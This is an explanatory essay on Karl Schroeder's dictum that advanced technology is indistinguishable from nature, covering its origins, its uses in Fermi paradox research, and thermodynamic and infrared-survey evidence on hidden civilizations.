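# Karl Schroeder's dictum "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from nature"

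## From the novel Permanence to the statement of 2011

"Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from nature" is a dictum by Karl Schroeder, a Canadian science fiction writer born in Manitoba in 1962. Since 2003 he has also worked as a futurist, advising clients such as the Canadian army on the long-term course of technology. In *The Deepening Paradox*, a 30 November post on his blog, Schroeder (2011) offered the dictum as a reason why astronomers have found no trace of other civilizations. He suggested that the most advanced ones may well exist, but that we would mistake their works for part of nature.

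The wording adapts the third of three "laws" about prediction by the British writer Arthur C. Clarke: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." Clarke added the law to *Profiles of the Future* (1962) only in a footnote to the revised edition of 1973, though people often credit it to the original edition. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* (2016) traces the first printing to a letter in the journal *Science* of 19 January 1968. Prucher (2009), in *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)*, points to a possible earlier source, a lecture of May 1967 whose transcript came out in 1972. The 1968 letter, available in the comments to Why Evolution Is True's *Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law* (2014), was about UFOs, so the law appeared alongside the question of missing aliens from its first printing. Clarke argued in the letter that interstellar travel would prove fairly simple engineering,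 two or three centuries after the control of nuclear fusion, and added: "The real mystery is the apparent absence of genuine UFO's."

The absence of alien civilizations is a puzzle because crossing the galaxy would take far less time than the galaxy has existed. About 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues where everybody was, and the Fermi paradox is named after him. The paradox is that technological civilizations ought to be common and old, yet there is no sign of them. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review of the problem, defines it broadly as the lack of any civilization detectable from Earth by any means, including by its large engineering works. The observed absence is called the Great Silence.

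Researchers in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, look for technosignatures, which are observable signs of a distant civilization's technology. Radio signals are the classic example. Another is waste heat, which any system must give off when it uses energy to do work. The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). A Type II civilization would need something like a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical swarm or shell of collectors around its star, and the warm collectors would glow in the infrared. People who use the scale tend to assume that civilizations climb it as they age and so become easier to see. Schroeder has rejected that assumption twice, for quite different reasons.

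### Intelligence as a passing adaptation

Schroeder first explored this idea in his 2002 novel *Permanence*. In the novel, humans have reached the stars, and the astrobiologist Herat studies what other civilizations left behind. The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković quotes Herat's reasoning at length in an essay that borrows the novel's title.

Herat begins by explaining that humans had set out expecting to meet minds like their own or higher ones, on the theory that complex thinking creatures naturally become conscious and stay that way. To their disappointment, they found that no species had kept its self-awareness throughout its history, and none had risen to a state above it. A species could travel between stars for millions of years, and making tools did not seem to require consciousness.

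His explanation is that intelligence is an adaptation, which natural selection preserves only while it is useful. Consciousness helps a species deal with situations it has not met before. Once the species masters a skill, it no longer needs to think about it, just as people walk without thinking and throw stones without working out the ballistics. Herat extends this to the sciences. A species that still has to think about physics has not mastered it. One that had would handle quantum mechanics as we handle a thrown stone, and could eventually keep a whole technological infrastructure running without any thought.

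He also argues from competition. Humans could move into a crocodile swamp with clever equipment, or drain it, but only for as long as the society behind the equipment held together. Over thousands or millions of years there will be uprisings, religious wars and system failures, and the crocodiles, which only have to swim and eat, will take the swamp back. On the scale of a galaxy, a species' own descendants displace it as the crocodiles displace the humans. The builders of Dis, a civilization about three billion years old, learned that this had happened to every starfaring species before them, and they tried to escape it. But on all their worlds, fitter offspring that didn't need tools, culture or records replaced them. The conscious travellers could always retake a planet, but given enough time they lost it again.

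The two arguments differ on whether technology survives. If mastery turns into instinct, the machinery outlives the thinking that produced it, but if toolless descendants win, the machinery disappears too. The story of Dis follows the argument about toolless descendants. Only that outcome would explain why we detect no alien civilizations, since creatures without tools produce no technosignatures.

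Ćirković's essay appeared as a preprint in 2004 and in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* in 2005. He called Schroeder's view "adaptationist", after the school in biology that explains most traits by natural selection alone, and described three stages in the history of a tool-using species. The species first adapts directly to its home planet, as *Homo sapiens* did for several hundred thousand years. It then switches quickly to adapting through technology and spreads over many planets. Finally, it returns much more slowly to direct adaptation, in scattered habitats that no longer form a civilization.

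The idea appealed to Schroeder because it can explain the silence of other civilizations even if they are much older than ours. Earth-like planets in the Milky Way average about 6.4 billion years old, against 4.56 billion for the Earth, so a typical inhabited world should have a long head start on ours. If civilizations climb the Kardashev scale, that head start makes the silence very hard to explain. Schroeder's picture avoids this problem because a species that develops faster also declines sooner.

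His main objection concerns safeguards. A civilization that saw the decline coming could build "concentric rings" of safety mechanisms, each of which starts up when the ones before it have failed. Any single ring will fail eventually, but Ćirković sees no reason why the whole system should, provided that it is vast enough and its owners keep adding to it. This is a serious difficulty because an answer to the Fermi paradox has to cover practically every civilization, and a single one that guarded itself successfully could have filled the galaxy. The builders of Dis tried something similar and failed, but their failure is fictional, and nobody has shown that all such attempts must fail. Maintaining the rings takes deliberate foresight, however, which is the trait that Herat expects selection to wear away. The dispute therefore depends on whether safeguards could also preserve the will to maintain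 them.

Ćirković was harsher a year later in *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox*, where he, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov (2005) judged the solution "ultimately quite unlikely", while granting that none of their arguments was decisive alone. They argue that full mastery requires a limit to what can be learned, which neither mathematics nor cosmology gives much reason to expect. They anticipate the reply that only useful knowledge counts, and leave the burden of proof with the adaptationist. They also argue that a civilization's works outlast it. Even on Schroeder's account, a civilization might spend millions of years at its technological height, long enough to build Dyson spheres, which would then stand empty for ages, much as the pyramids do. Early searches in the Sun's neighbourhood had found none.

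### Rewilding and the wetland

By 2008 Schroeder was consulting on "green" technologies, and his answer to the paradox had changed. His blog post *The invisibility of advanced civilizations*, whose first comment dates from 5 April 2008, contains a note he had written to Ćirković. The argument is now economic and doesn't involve fading minds. It starts from ecosystem services, which nature supplies for free and which people can price by working out what it would cost to supply them another way. His example is the greenbelt around Toronto, where forests filter the region's groundwater more cheaply than any treatment plant could.

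Schroeder also describes what he calls partial programs, procedures that leave key steps of a calculation to the physical world. For example, a baseball fielder can reach a high ball without solving differential equations, by running so that the ball stays at a fixed angle to the horizon. In his view, a civilization that handed over as much of its calculation as possible in this way would need less energy than one that turned planets into computers.

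A settlement that lives wholly on ecosystem services has no environmental footprint. Our ways of detecting technology mostly pick up the waste of systems that run against natural processes or alongside them, so we would have nothing to detect from such a settlement. A civilization that fitted into its surroundings in both respects would be "invisible by definition". Schroeder had thus set out the reasoning behind the dictum more than three years before the 2011 statement. He made an exception for empty space, which provides few or no ecosystem services, so a spacefaring civilization would still be visible between its worlds. He did not repeat this exception in 2011, and it is a large one, because much of what astronomers hope to find, above all Dyson spheres, would be in open space.

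The name for the idea came soon afterwards. Schroeder (2009), in *Keynote Address, O'Reilly Open Source Conference 2009*, lists a fifteen-minute talk in San Jose on 24 July titled "The Rewilding: A Metaphor". Schroeder (2009), in *My O'Reilly talk is now online*, described its theme as the capstone to the ideas in two of his novels, *Ventus* and *Lady of Mazes*. By rewilding he means a future in which people give up control of the systems that nature runs well and build only what nature cannot supply. According to one viewer's summary, Immoderate Stoic's *Karl Schroeder on "Rewilding"*, the talk claims that the next breakthrough in technology lies in understanding when to leave things alone. Economies now get this wrong because they have no good way to represent what a natural water table is worth, so they build the filtration plant and lose the water table.

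Schroeder developed the water example in an interview from the summer of 2010, published that December as Solar Ricardo's *Detournement and Re-Wilding* (2010). People who understand wetlands can integrate one into the city to clean the water, whereas people without that knowledge have to build a filtration plant. Schroeder calls the wetland approach "the highest technology" and insists that it is no step back. In this sense, an advanced society knows more and therefore needs less apparatus. He also had no sympathy with a return to the land. He told the interviewer that nine billion people could not live by hunting and gardening, and that the best place to preserve the environment is a high-rise.

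The wetland example exposes an ambiguity in the dictum. A stranger who looked at the wetland would correctly see a marsh, though one that also does a job. A machine so refined that a stranger mistakes it for a marsh is a different case. In the same interview Schroeder goes further and denies any distinction between nature and technology, saying that if people replace nature with technology, then technology becomes their natural world and evolves on its own. (He also presents rewilding there as the successor to thalience, his earlier idea that computers might form their own view of the world.) "Indistinguishable from nature" can therefore mean that nature does the work of technology, that technology has come to look like nature, or that the two words no longer mark a difference, and only the first two meanings bear on what a telescope would detect.

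### The argument of 2011

The occasion for the dictum was a paper by Keith Wiley of the University of Washington. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argued that researchers had dropped self-replicating probes from the discussion for poor reasons. Such a probe would mine material at each star it reached, build copies of itself and send them on, so that its makers paid only for the first generation. Earlier authors had put the time such probes need to fill the galaxy at between 4 million and 300 million years. To estimate how many should have reached our solar system, Wiley multiplied four quantities:

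N = S × f × m × G

S is the number of societies that have ever arisen around the galaxy's stars, including colonies; f is the fraction that send out probes; m is the number of missions each one launches; and G is the fraction of the galaxy that a mission reaches. Wiley's cautious values (100,000 societies, a tenth of them sending probes, one mission each, a hundredth of the galaxy) give 100 probes. His generous values (10 billion societies, all of them sending probes, ten missions each, the whole galaxy) give 100 billion. He called this result absurd and took its absurdity as a measure of how serious the paradox is. The inputs are guesses, but even the cautious ones give a number well above zero.

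Much of the paper disputes the standard solutions to the Fermi paradox. Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued that no prudent civilization would build such probes, for fear that one would mutate and multiply like a cancer. Wiley replied that exploring the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through some 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without a malignancy. Geoffrey Landis had proposed that colonies that lose interest in expansion would hem in those that keep it. Wiley's simulations gave colonies a limited lifespan, or a small chance of changing their minds, and expansion then got past these barriers. Against the idea that a whole interstellar society would collapse together, he pointed out that there would be little traffic between systems. If one ship carrying 200 colonists left every twenty years, and four neighbouring systems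 shared them, each would receive fifty people, which hardly seems enough to spread a collapse.

Wiley's preferred solution was Robert Freitas's suggestion that probes may already be here without our having noticed. Wiley added that this might explain how we had missed a few probes, but he could not see how it would explain missing millions.

Schroeder took the paper as having brought the subject almost back to where Fermi left it. His own argument in the post, set out in steps, runs like this:

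1. If any species in our galaxy had overtaken us by a couple of centuries at some time in the past couple of billion years, evidence of it should be present in our own solar system.
2. Nobody has found such evidence, and nobody has come across a Dyson sphere among the stars.
3. So either advanced civilizations do not exist, or they exist and we cannot tell them from natural systems.
4. SETI is a search for waste: waste heat, waste light, waste electromagnetic signals.
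5. Suppose that successful civilizations produce no such waste, because technology grows ever more efficient until machines come close to thermodynamic equilibrium with their surroundings.
6. Then SETI would fail even if such civilizations were plentiful.
7. Suppose also that life turns out to be a common or likely development.
8. Then the Great Silence is evidence that artificial and natural systems end up indistinguishable, and astronomy has given us a look at our own future.

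Schroeder favors the invisible civilizations at step 3, but he presents step 7 as something still to learn. An empty galaxy and a galaxy of perfectly efficient civilizations would both be silent, so we cannot tell which one we live in without separate reasons to expect other civilizations. The conclusion also requires technology to be common, so a galaxy full of bacteria would satisfy step 7 without supporting step 8. Schroeder thought the planet counts of 2011 (700 known, with billions of Earth-like worlds in prospect) had more or less disproved the "rare Earth" view. Those counts bear on how many places life could start, but not on how often it develops technology.

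He also holds that the silence falsifies rival pictures of the future that include Dyson spheres or Matrioshka brains, which are computing complexes that consume the resources of a whole stellar system. This argument also needs step 7, although he does not say so, because if nobody else is out there, the lack of Dyson spheres is no evidence of where technology tends. He concedes that he knew of no comprehensive search for them. He assumes step 5 without arguing for it, and whether any working system can avoid waste is a question for physics.

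Probes are a further difficulty because someone might come across one even if it gave off no detectable waste. Schroeder answers that perhaps we do not know what to look for. He credits the basic idea to Freitas and says he is prepared to take it much further. To go unnoticed, a probe would have to pass for a rock or some other natural object, as well as produce little waste.

Schroeder describes the dictum as a refinement of the argument in *Permanence*, and in both, those who last become one with their environment. But in the novel, the galaxy is quiet because intelligence fades and hardly anyone makes things any more. Under the dictum, technology at its most advanced is still in use, and the galaxy is quiet because that technology blends in. The two would leave different traces. Herat's galaxy has ruins in it, and the objection about durable works applies to it fully. The dictum escapes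 that objection only in part, because a civilization that became efficient late would have been wasteful earlier, and some of what it built then might still be standing.

Schroeder wrote in the post that he had "lately been trumpeting" his revision of Clarke's law. The exact sentence does not appear in the 2008 post, the 2010 interview, or a reading list that Schroeder posted in *talks* on 19 October 2011 after a conference in Jackson Hole. The list does include authors with similar ideas, who treat matter as its own designer and the mind as extending into its surroundings. The wording may have been new that autumn, or he may have tried it out only in speech.

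By the following May, the idea had a name, "Schroeder's Law". Danaylov (2012), in *Karl Schroeder*, introduces a long interview in which the two discussed the law as a solution to the Fermi paradox. He also prints Schroeder's definition of rewilding as what happens when people erase the distinction between the natural and the artificial. Schroeder again gives the example of a wetland replacing a treatment plant, but adds that rewilding is not supposed to compromise anyone's ambitions. People who need a nuclear power plant still build one, unless a partnership with some natural system would give the same result. The dictum works as an answer to the Fermi paradox only if advanced civilizations are invisible from a distance, but a nuclear plant gives off a good deal of heat, so a civilization could follow this programme and still be visible.

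## How futurists and researchers used the dictum, 2011 to 2025

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, was more interested in what the dictum implied about the future of technology than about aliens. He had argued in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010) that technology as a whole has tendencies of its own. In *Undetectable Technology*, an undated post on his blog The Technium, he called Schroeder's answer to the Fermi paradox very plausible. He reasoned that if the lack of alien signals shows where technology ends up, then technology tends to become "natural", both in the way that an organism is and in the way that a self-regulating planet is. He admitted that his own book had not gone that far.

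Kelly also pictured civilizations whose messages look like natural radiation, and he called the result "natural technological camouflage". This differs from efficiency, which hides a machine by leaving no waste for astronomers to record. A camouflaged transmitter can send a strong signal, as long as the signal resembles something astronomers already expect. Astronomers might then have recorded the signal and misclassified it, in which case someone could still find it in an archive.

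The astronomy news site Universe Today turned the dictum into a rule that a civilization that lasts long enough will "inevitably" go green, until it leaves no detectable waste. Schroeder had only asked his readers to suppose this. The article also covered searches for industrial waste, such as fission waste dumped into a star or tritium leaking from fusion plants, which would fail too if the waste did not exist. But a planet that ran on sunlight and recycled all its metal would be green by any ordinary standard, and it might still be detectable from solar collectors covering half its deserts or from the lights of its cities.

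Venkatesh Rao used the dictum without reference to aliens in his June 2012 Ribbonfarm essay *Towards an Appreciative View of Technology*. He quoted it without naming Schroeder and called it the perfect punchline for five years of his essays, on subjects such as landfills, rusty ships and container shipping. He meant mainly that technology expresses the same "deeper lawfulness" that produces forests and bears, rather than that machines can look like trees. He thought technology does this best when narrow human concerns don't interfere. On this reading, a container port is already as natural as a bear, even though people can easily tell it from nature.

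Some of Rao's readers were not persuaded. One thought Clarke's "magic" was the better word, because people use technology to do things that nature does not, such as moving on wheels or making fire on demand. Another asked for an example. Rao suggested the Supertrees, the tall artificial trees in a Singapore garden, and the reader replied that they don't grow or reproduce, need massive inputs and leave waste behind. A third proposed a kind of Turing test, in which a judge would decide whether a phenomenon was natural. Testing the dictum would require something similar, and the test would also have to specify the judge's distance from the phenomenon.

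### The Sustainability Solution

Researchers had begun to connect the Great Silence with ecological restraint before Schroeder wrote his 2011 post. In February 2009, Jacob Haqq-Misra, a meteorologist, and Seth Baum, a geographer, published *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. They challenged the assumption that civilizations grow exponentially, or by a constant percentage in each period.

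Nikolai Kardashev assumed that human energy use would keep rising by 1% a year, according to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024). At that rate, it grows tenfold every 231 years. A civilization would go from Kardashev's Type I to Type II, a hundred-trillion-fold increase, in about 3,200 years.

Haqq-Misra and Baum doubted that any civilization could sustain exponential growth. The Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so exponentially growing consumption must eventually outrun supply. Many human populations have collapsed after exhausting their resources. Others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, are plainly intelligent but never grew exponentially. If the same is true elsewhere, the lack of evidence for extraterrestrials rules out only civilizations that sustain exponential expansion. The galaxy could still contain slower-growing civilizations that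 have not had time to reach us, or the remains of faster-growing ones that collapsed, perhaps after colonizing all of it.

The Sustainability Solution differs from the dictum in that none of its civilizations needs to be hidden. They go undetected only because they are far away, small or dead. Slow growers, the survivors of a collapse, or an automatic system that outlived its builders could still transmit radio signals. Their planets' atmospheres would probably show signs of life, such as oxygen and ozone. Haqq-Misra and Baum thought the best approach might be to search our own solar system for probes, which could be ten meters across or less. Most of these searches would fail to detect Schroeder's efficient civilizations.

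They also argued that the silence makes it somewhat more likely, but does not prove, that humanity must turn to sustainable development to avoid collapse. For instance, the limit to growth may lie beyond the scale of a planet, in which case a civilization could safely grow until it had filled its solar system.

The main objection is that sustainable civilizations can also spread. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) faults the Sustainability Solution for treating a galactic civilization as a single unit that grows and fails together. A galaxy could fill up with colonies that each use resources sustainably. To prevent that, every long-lived civilization would have to refuse forever to launch a colony ship, and such a refusal has little to do with sustainability. Wiley added that on Earth the fast expanders displaced the slow ones. He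 concluded that growth would have to fail on practically every home world before the first colonists left. Ćirković's review *Fermi's Paradox* repeats his complaint about *Permanence*, that the explanation has to apply to every civilization and leaves the absence of great engineering works unexplained.

The growth would also have to be very slow. Haqq-Misra and Baum estimate that a technological civilization needs 1 to 100 million years to spread through the galaxy, and that the galaxy's thin disk is about 10 billion years old. An early civilization that took a hundred times as long as the upper estimate would be finishing about now.

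Two later papers, both from 2024, at least make it easier to imagine energy use levelling off. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* suggests that if a modest area of panels can meet humanity's needs, other civilizations may not need Dyson spheres either. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* describes ten possible futures for Earth. In three of them, energy use has settled at a level above today's. Only one combines rapid growth with elements of a Dyson sphere, and artificial intelligence drives that growth. These are invented futures for a single species, so we cannot infer from them what most civilizations do.

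### Civilizations that merge with their surroundings

*Qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* (Ivanov, Beamín et al., 2020), published in an astronomy journal, presents an idea close to the dictum but does not mention Schroeder. It ranks civilizations by how they deal with their environment. A Class 0 civilization uses its environment as it is, as animals do, and a Class 1 civilization changes it with clothes and buildings. A Class 2 civilization changes itself to fit, for example through genetic engineering. A Class 3 civilization merges with its environment and converts dead matter into "thinking matter".

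Ivanov and colleagues combined this ranking with the Kardashev scale, so that one axis shows how much energy a civilization has and the other shows how well it uses that energy. The two don't have to rise together. Gene editing, for example, is a large advance that takes far less energy than nuclear physics. If a civilization can progress without using more energy, it may not become easier to detect, and even a very powerful one might exist unnoticed in the Milky Way. They therefore advised astronomers to look for societies near our own level, or for beacons that more advanced ones had deliberately set up.

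Ivanov and colleagues summed up their view by rephrasing Clarke: "sufficiently advanced civilizations are indistinguishable from nature". They credited the idea to a 2018 book by Ćirković and a 1971 work by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. But if "advanced" means Class 3, and Class 3 means full integration with the environment, the sentence is nearly true by definition. Whether civilizations actually develop in that direction remains an open question. Integration also would not guarantee that they stayed hidden. Ivanov and colleagues considered a civilization that had turned its whole galaxy into a computer, and granted that an infrared survey might detect the heat it lost.

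*Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018) lists "advanced" as a deprecated term because it echoes old rankings of human societies from primitive to advanced, and recommends stating the scale or nature of the technology instead. The dictum would be hard to rewrite that way. For Schroeder's wetland, "advanced" means the builders know more, while on the Kardashev scale it means they use more energy.

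### Burnout and awakening

The Sustainability Solution assumes that exponential growth fails, but it does not identify one mechanism that would stop every civilization. Wong and Bartlett proposed one, drawn from the study of cities, in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022). In 2007 the physicist Luís Bettencourt and his colleagues had shown that many properties of cities, including wages, patents, crime and total energy consumption, grow faster than population. These properties rise in proportion to N^β, where N is the population and β is about 1.2 for social quantities. Doubling a city's population therefore multiplies its social quantities by 2^1.2 ≈ 2.3. Bettencourt's team attributed this to residents of larger cities having more contacts.

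Their equation for growth is

dN/dt = (Y₀/E) N^β − (R/E) N

Here Y₀N^β is the flow of resources in a city of N people, R is the resources needed to maintain one person, and E is the resources needed to add one. If β were below 1, maintenance would eventually use up all the resources and the population would level off. With β above 1, resources grow faster than maintenance needs, and the equation gives an infinite population after a finite time. No real city can reach this "singularity", and it will collapse first unless a major innovation changes the terms of the equation and starts a new cycle of growth.

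The time between these resets shrinks roughly as 1/N^(β−1), where N is population. With β at 1.2, a tenfold rise in population divides the interval by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. A city that at first needed a major innovation every 16 years would need one about every 10 years after growing tenfold, and about every 6 after growing a hundredfold.

Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning humanity into a single city in this sense, because people no longer have to live near each other to interact. A planetary civilization would then face the same shrinking intervals. Eventually it would need a reset faster than it could invent one, and it would collapse or regress, which they call "asymptotic burnout". They add that exchanges between artificial agents might push β higher, since human attention would no longer limit the number of contacts.

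They claim that with β between 1 and 2 the intervals add up to an infinite time, so a civilization could in principle keep meeting its deadlines forever. The sum is infinite if each cycle adds a similar number of people. But if the population grew tenfold in every cycle, all the intervals together would come to less than three times the first, even with β at 1.2.

The way out is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilization understands where it is heading and gives up unlimited growth for stability and well-being. It has to understand this early enough to work out what to do before burnout. Wong and Bartlett mention as small precedents the ban on ozone-damaging chemicals, the cut in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the moratorium on whaling. Civilizations would then be either very short-lived or long-lived, and neither kind would expand across the galaxy.

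Wong and Bartlett cite Schroeder only near the end, as a parallel. They write that civilizations may be hard or impossible to detect after an awakening, and that this would agree with his view that "Any sufficiently advanced civilization will be indistinguishable from Nature". This quotation replaces Schroeder's "technology" with "civilization". The altered wording is closer to that of Ivanov and colleagues, whom they cite alongside him, and it changes the meaning. The toolless descendants in *Permanence* could loosely be called a civilization, but they have no technology for the original dictum to describe. Wong and Bartlett accept that a stable civilization might still be detectable after an awakening through radio transmissions, industrial gases or structures in space, although one close to burnout would probably be easier to detect.

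Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, replied that findings about cities do not justify conclusions about whole civilizations. This is a well-known mistake in statistics. Comparisons between countries, for example, had linked dietary fat with breast cancer, but the link did not appear when researchers looked at individual women. The fall of a city also does not show that its civilization fell. Wong and Bartlett had mentioned Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá, but according to the reply, neighbors or successors took over much of what each city had built up. β also varies, and for crime in India it averages 0.87, below the threshold for runaway growth. Places earlier on the curve can learn from those further along, and governments can act on research, including research about burnout.

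Jackson and Criado-Perez accept the findings about cities and claim only that some civilizations have a real chance of escaping. That is enough to weaken burnout as an answer to the Fermi paradox, since a few that kept growing could become visible across the galaxy. Their historical argument is weaker, because Wong and Bartlett predict a planetary collapse that has not happened yet, so its absence is no evidence against them. A better argument is that the ability to control a crisis may itself grow faster than population. The data on cities offer some support for this, because patents grow faster than population. If large societies invent faster as well as needing to, they may always innovate in time to avoid collapse.

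### Technospheres that fold back into biospheres

The philosopher Lukáš Likavčan has made the most use of the dictum itself. *The Grass of the Universe* (Likavčan 2025), first posted in November 2024, combines it with the Sustainability Solution. The paper is about the technosphere, the planet-wide network of machines, transport, communications and institutions that some geologists treat as a new layer of the Earth. A new layer lasts only if it fits the older ones, both in what it takes from them and in the waste it returns.

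Likavčan's model case is the rise of photosynthesis. Cyanobacteria drew energy from sunlight, but the oxygen they released poisoned much of the life around them. The survivors evolved to use oxygen or retreated to places without it. The technosphere now has a similar problem with carbon dioxide. Likavčan argues that if it solves this problem, it will match the flows of the biosphere so closely that nobody could tell the two apart: "successful technospheres fold back into biospheres". He suggests this might happen at Type I on the Kardashev scale or earlier. He calls the conclusion speculative and says it still needs theoretical support and evidence.

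Likavčan bases one step of the argument on a theorem from cybernetics, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, and infers that a technosphere able to regulate the biosphere would become indistinguishable from the biosphere. But a model need not look like the thing it models. A thermostat, for example, tracks a room's temperature without resembling the room.

The history of oxygen also suggests that technology would not become invisible by merging with nature. Oxygen became part of the living Earth, and it is now one of the signs of life that a distant astronomer could detect. A technosphere that merged back into its biosphere would likewise leave the planet looking inhabited, though the astronomer would not learn that any of the life there could build a radio.

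Likavčan reports that Ćirković disagrees and, in his 2018 book, holds that Dyson spheres and other projects detectable from afar are a better route to sustainability than deliberately avoiding growth. A star like the Sun shines for billions of years, so a civilization that lived on its light would have a secure energy supply for longer than the Earth has existed. It would also be among the easiest civilizations to detect. If Ćirković is right, a society can be sustainable without being hard to detect, and the Sustainability Solution doesn't support the dictum.

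### Four senses of "indistinguishable"

The line between nature and artifice goes back to Aristotle, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) finds that current searches still use it as a criterion. By 2025 people were using the dictum to describe at least four ways of crossing that line.

In Schroeder's 2011 argument and Universe Today's discussion of "green" civilizations, the dictum describes technology that wastes nothing. The machines could look completely artificial up close, but they escape notice because they give off nothing that stands out from their surroundings.

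Kelly's camouflage is an example of technology that imitates nature. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) similarly suggests that a billion-year-old culture might manipulate matter and spacetime in ways that "simply mimic nature itself". Such a culture could use enormous amounts of energy, but it would stay hidden only as long as astronomers misidentified what they saw, so better instruments might expose it.

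Schroeder's wetland is the standard example of technology made of natural systems, and Likavčan extends the idea to a whole planet. Yogi Hale Hendlin, an environmental philosopher, put the dictum at the head of a 2026 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which QOSHE reposted as *Compost modernity!* (2026). According to Longreads (2026), his subject is solarpunk, a vision of the future in which people take their cues from living systems. One of his examples is the chinampa, a raised garden bed that farmers anchor in a shallow lake and feed with silt from the canals. Like the wetland, it is a technology that an observer could accurately describe as plants and mud.

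Rao and Lem both describe technology that merges with physical law. In Rao's mild version, machines follow the same physical laws as forests. That is true of every machine, including the radio transmitters that SETI hopes to hear, so it cannot explain the Great Silence. In Lem's much stronger version, the laws of physics are themselves partly the work of civilizations, so an astronomer would have no untouched nature to compare a signal with.

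## What thermodynamics and sky surveys say about hidden technology

Schroeder's 2011 argument requires machines to be close to equilibrium with their surroundings and to form "an ecology where nothing is wasted", a phrase quoted in The Technium. But real ecologies recycle matter, not energy. A forest reuses the same nitrogen many times, while the sunlight it absorbs passes through once and leaves as heat.

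Over time, a civilization's machines must give off as much energy as they take in, because energy is conserved and no store can go on filling for millions of years. Doing work doesn't use the energy up. A motor's energy ends up as heat from friction, and a computer's as warm air. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, compares this with a biosphere, where activity also ends in waste heat. Some energy could leave in another form, such as a radio beam, but astronomers could look for that too. Greater efficiency gets more done with each joule, but the joule still has to leave, so a civilization gives off less energy only if it takes in less.

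Full equilibrium would also stop the machines. An engine needs a difference to drive it, usually in temperature, and the largest share of heat it can turn into work is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), which is zero when the two temperatures are equal. Living things are far from equilibrium. They run on light from the Sun's surface, which is at about 5,800 K, and shed heat at about 290 K, so a machine that resembled them would still give off heat.

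A civilization does have some choice over how warm its waste heat is. Suppose a Dyson sphere of radius R absorbs all the light of a star of luminosity L and radiates it from its outer surface as a perfect emitter. The power going in equals the power coming out, L = 4πR²σT⁴, and therefore

T = (L/4πR²σ)^(1/4)

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. The Sun's luminosity is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, 1 astronomical unit, would have a temperature of about 394 K, and one at 10 astronomical units about 125 K. The larger sphere glows most strongly at about 23 micrometres instead of 7, but it radiates the same total power, spread over a hundred times the area. Space itself is at 2.7 K. To come within 1% of that temperature, a sphere around the Sun would need a radius of about 1.6 light-years, more than a third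 of the way to the nearest star.

Building so large also gains little. By the simple engine formula, lowering the sphere's temperature from 394 K to 125 K raises the share of sunlight available for work from about 93% to 98%, but requires a hundred times the surface area. Wright concludes that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. Builders on this scale who use material efficiently would therefore tend to make warm structures, which infrared telescopes are well suited to finding.

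### Living within a planet's sunlight

A weaker version of Schroeder's claim holds. A planet radiates as much power in heat as it absorbs in sunlight, whether or not anyone lives there. If a civilization ran entirely on that sunlight, its panels would turn some of it into electricity, its machines would turn the electricity into heat, and the planet would emit about as much heat as it would with bare ground. The match isn't perfect, because a panel darker than the ground beneath it absorbs slightly more sunlight. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* makes the same point about planetary life in general, which nobody could detect by its heat alone.

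Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Earth absorbs roughly 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, about 5,000 times as much. The heat from our fuels adds to what the Earth radiates, but the addition is negligible at a distance. That would change if human energy use, which has doubled in about 30 years, kept growing at the same rate. In about 400 years it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and if the energy came from fuel, the planet would warm by about 50 K.

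A civilization that wanted to stay hidden in this way would have to limit itself to about 10¹⁷ watts per planet, or one part in four billion of the Sun's output. That is still thousands of times what we use. It could also settle other planets under the same limit, and a hundred billion of them would together use about 10²⁸ watts, less than a hundred-millionth of the galaxy's starlight. Thermodynamics therefore allows the galaxy to be crowded but inconspicuous, as long as everyone stays on planets. Schroeder made nearly the same exception in his 2008 note for empty space, where there is no ecosystem to hide in.

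A planet's atmosphere would still reveal life even if its technology blended into nature, which Crawford (2026) sees as a possible test in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*. An Earth-like planet might produce technological species dozens of times over a billion years or more, so finding many rich biospheres but no sign of technology would hint at hidden civilizations. The same finding could also mean that something usually keeps complex life from developing technology.

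### What the infrared surveys found

The largest search for galaxy-spanning civilizations used WISE, a satellite that mapped the sky at four infrared wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres. If a civilization captured most of its galaxy's starlight, the galaxy would look dim in visible light and unusually bright at the longer WISE wavelengths. For the 2015 paper in the series *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, astronomers selected sources that were larger than a point, checked some 76,000 images by eye, and modelled the reddest galaxies as old stars plus alien waste heat. The model deliberately left out dust, which also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so it gives an upper limit on the waste heat.

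A team that examined about 100,000 galaxies found none that could be turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty were consistent with a figure above 50%, probably because they are dusty and forming stars quickly, though the team had not confirmed this for each one. The team also checked 1,732 hydrogen clouds from two radio surveys, because a galaxy whose stars were all enclosed might look like gas without stars. None was bright in infrared with little or no visible light.

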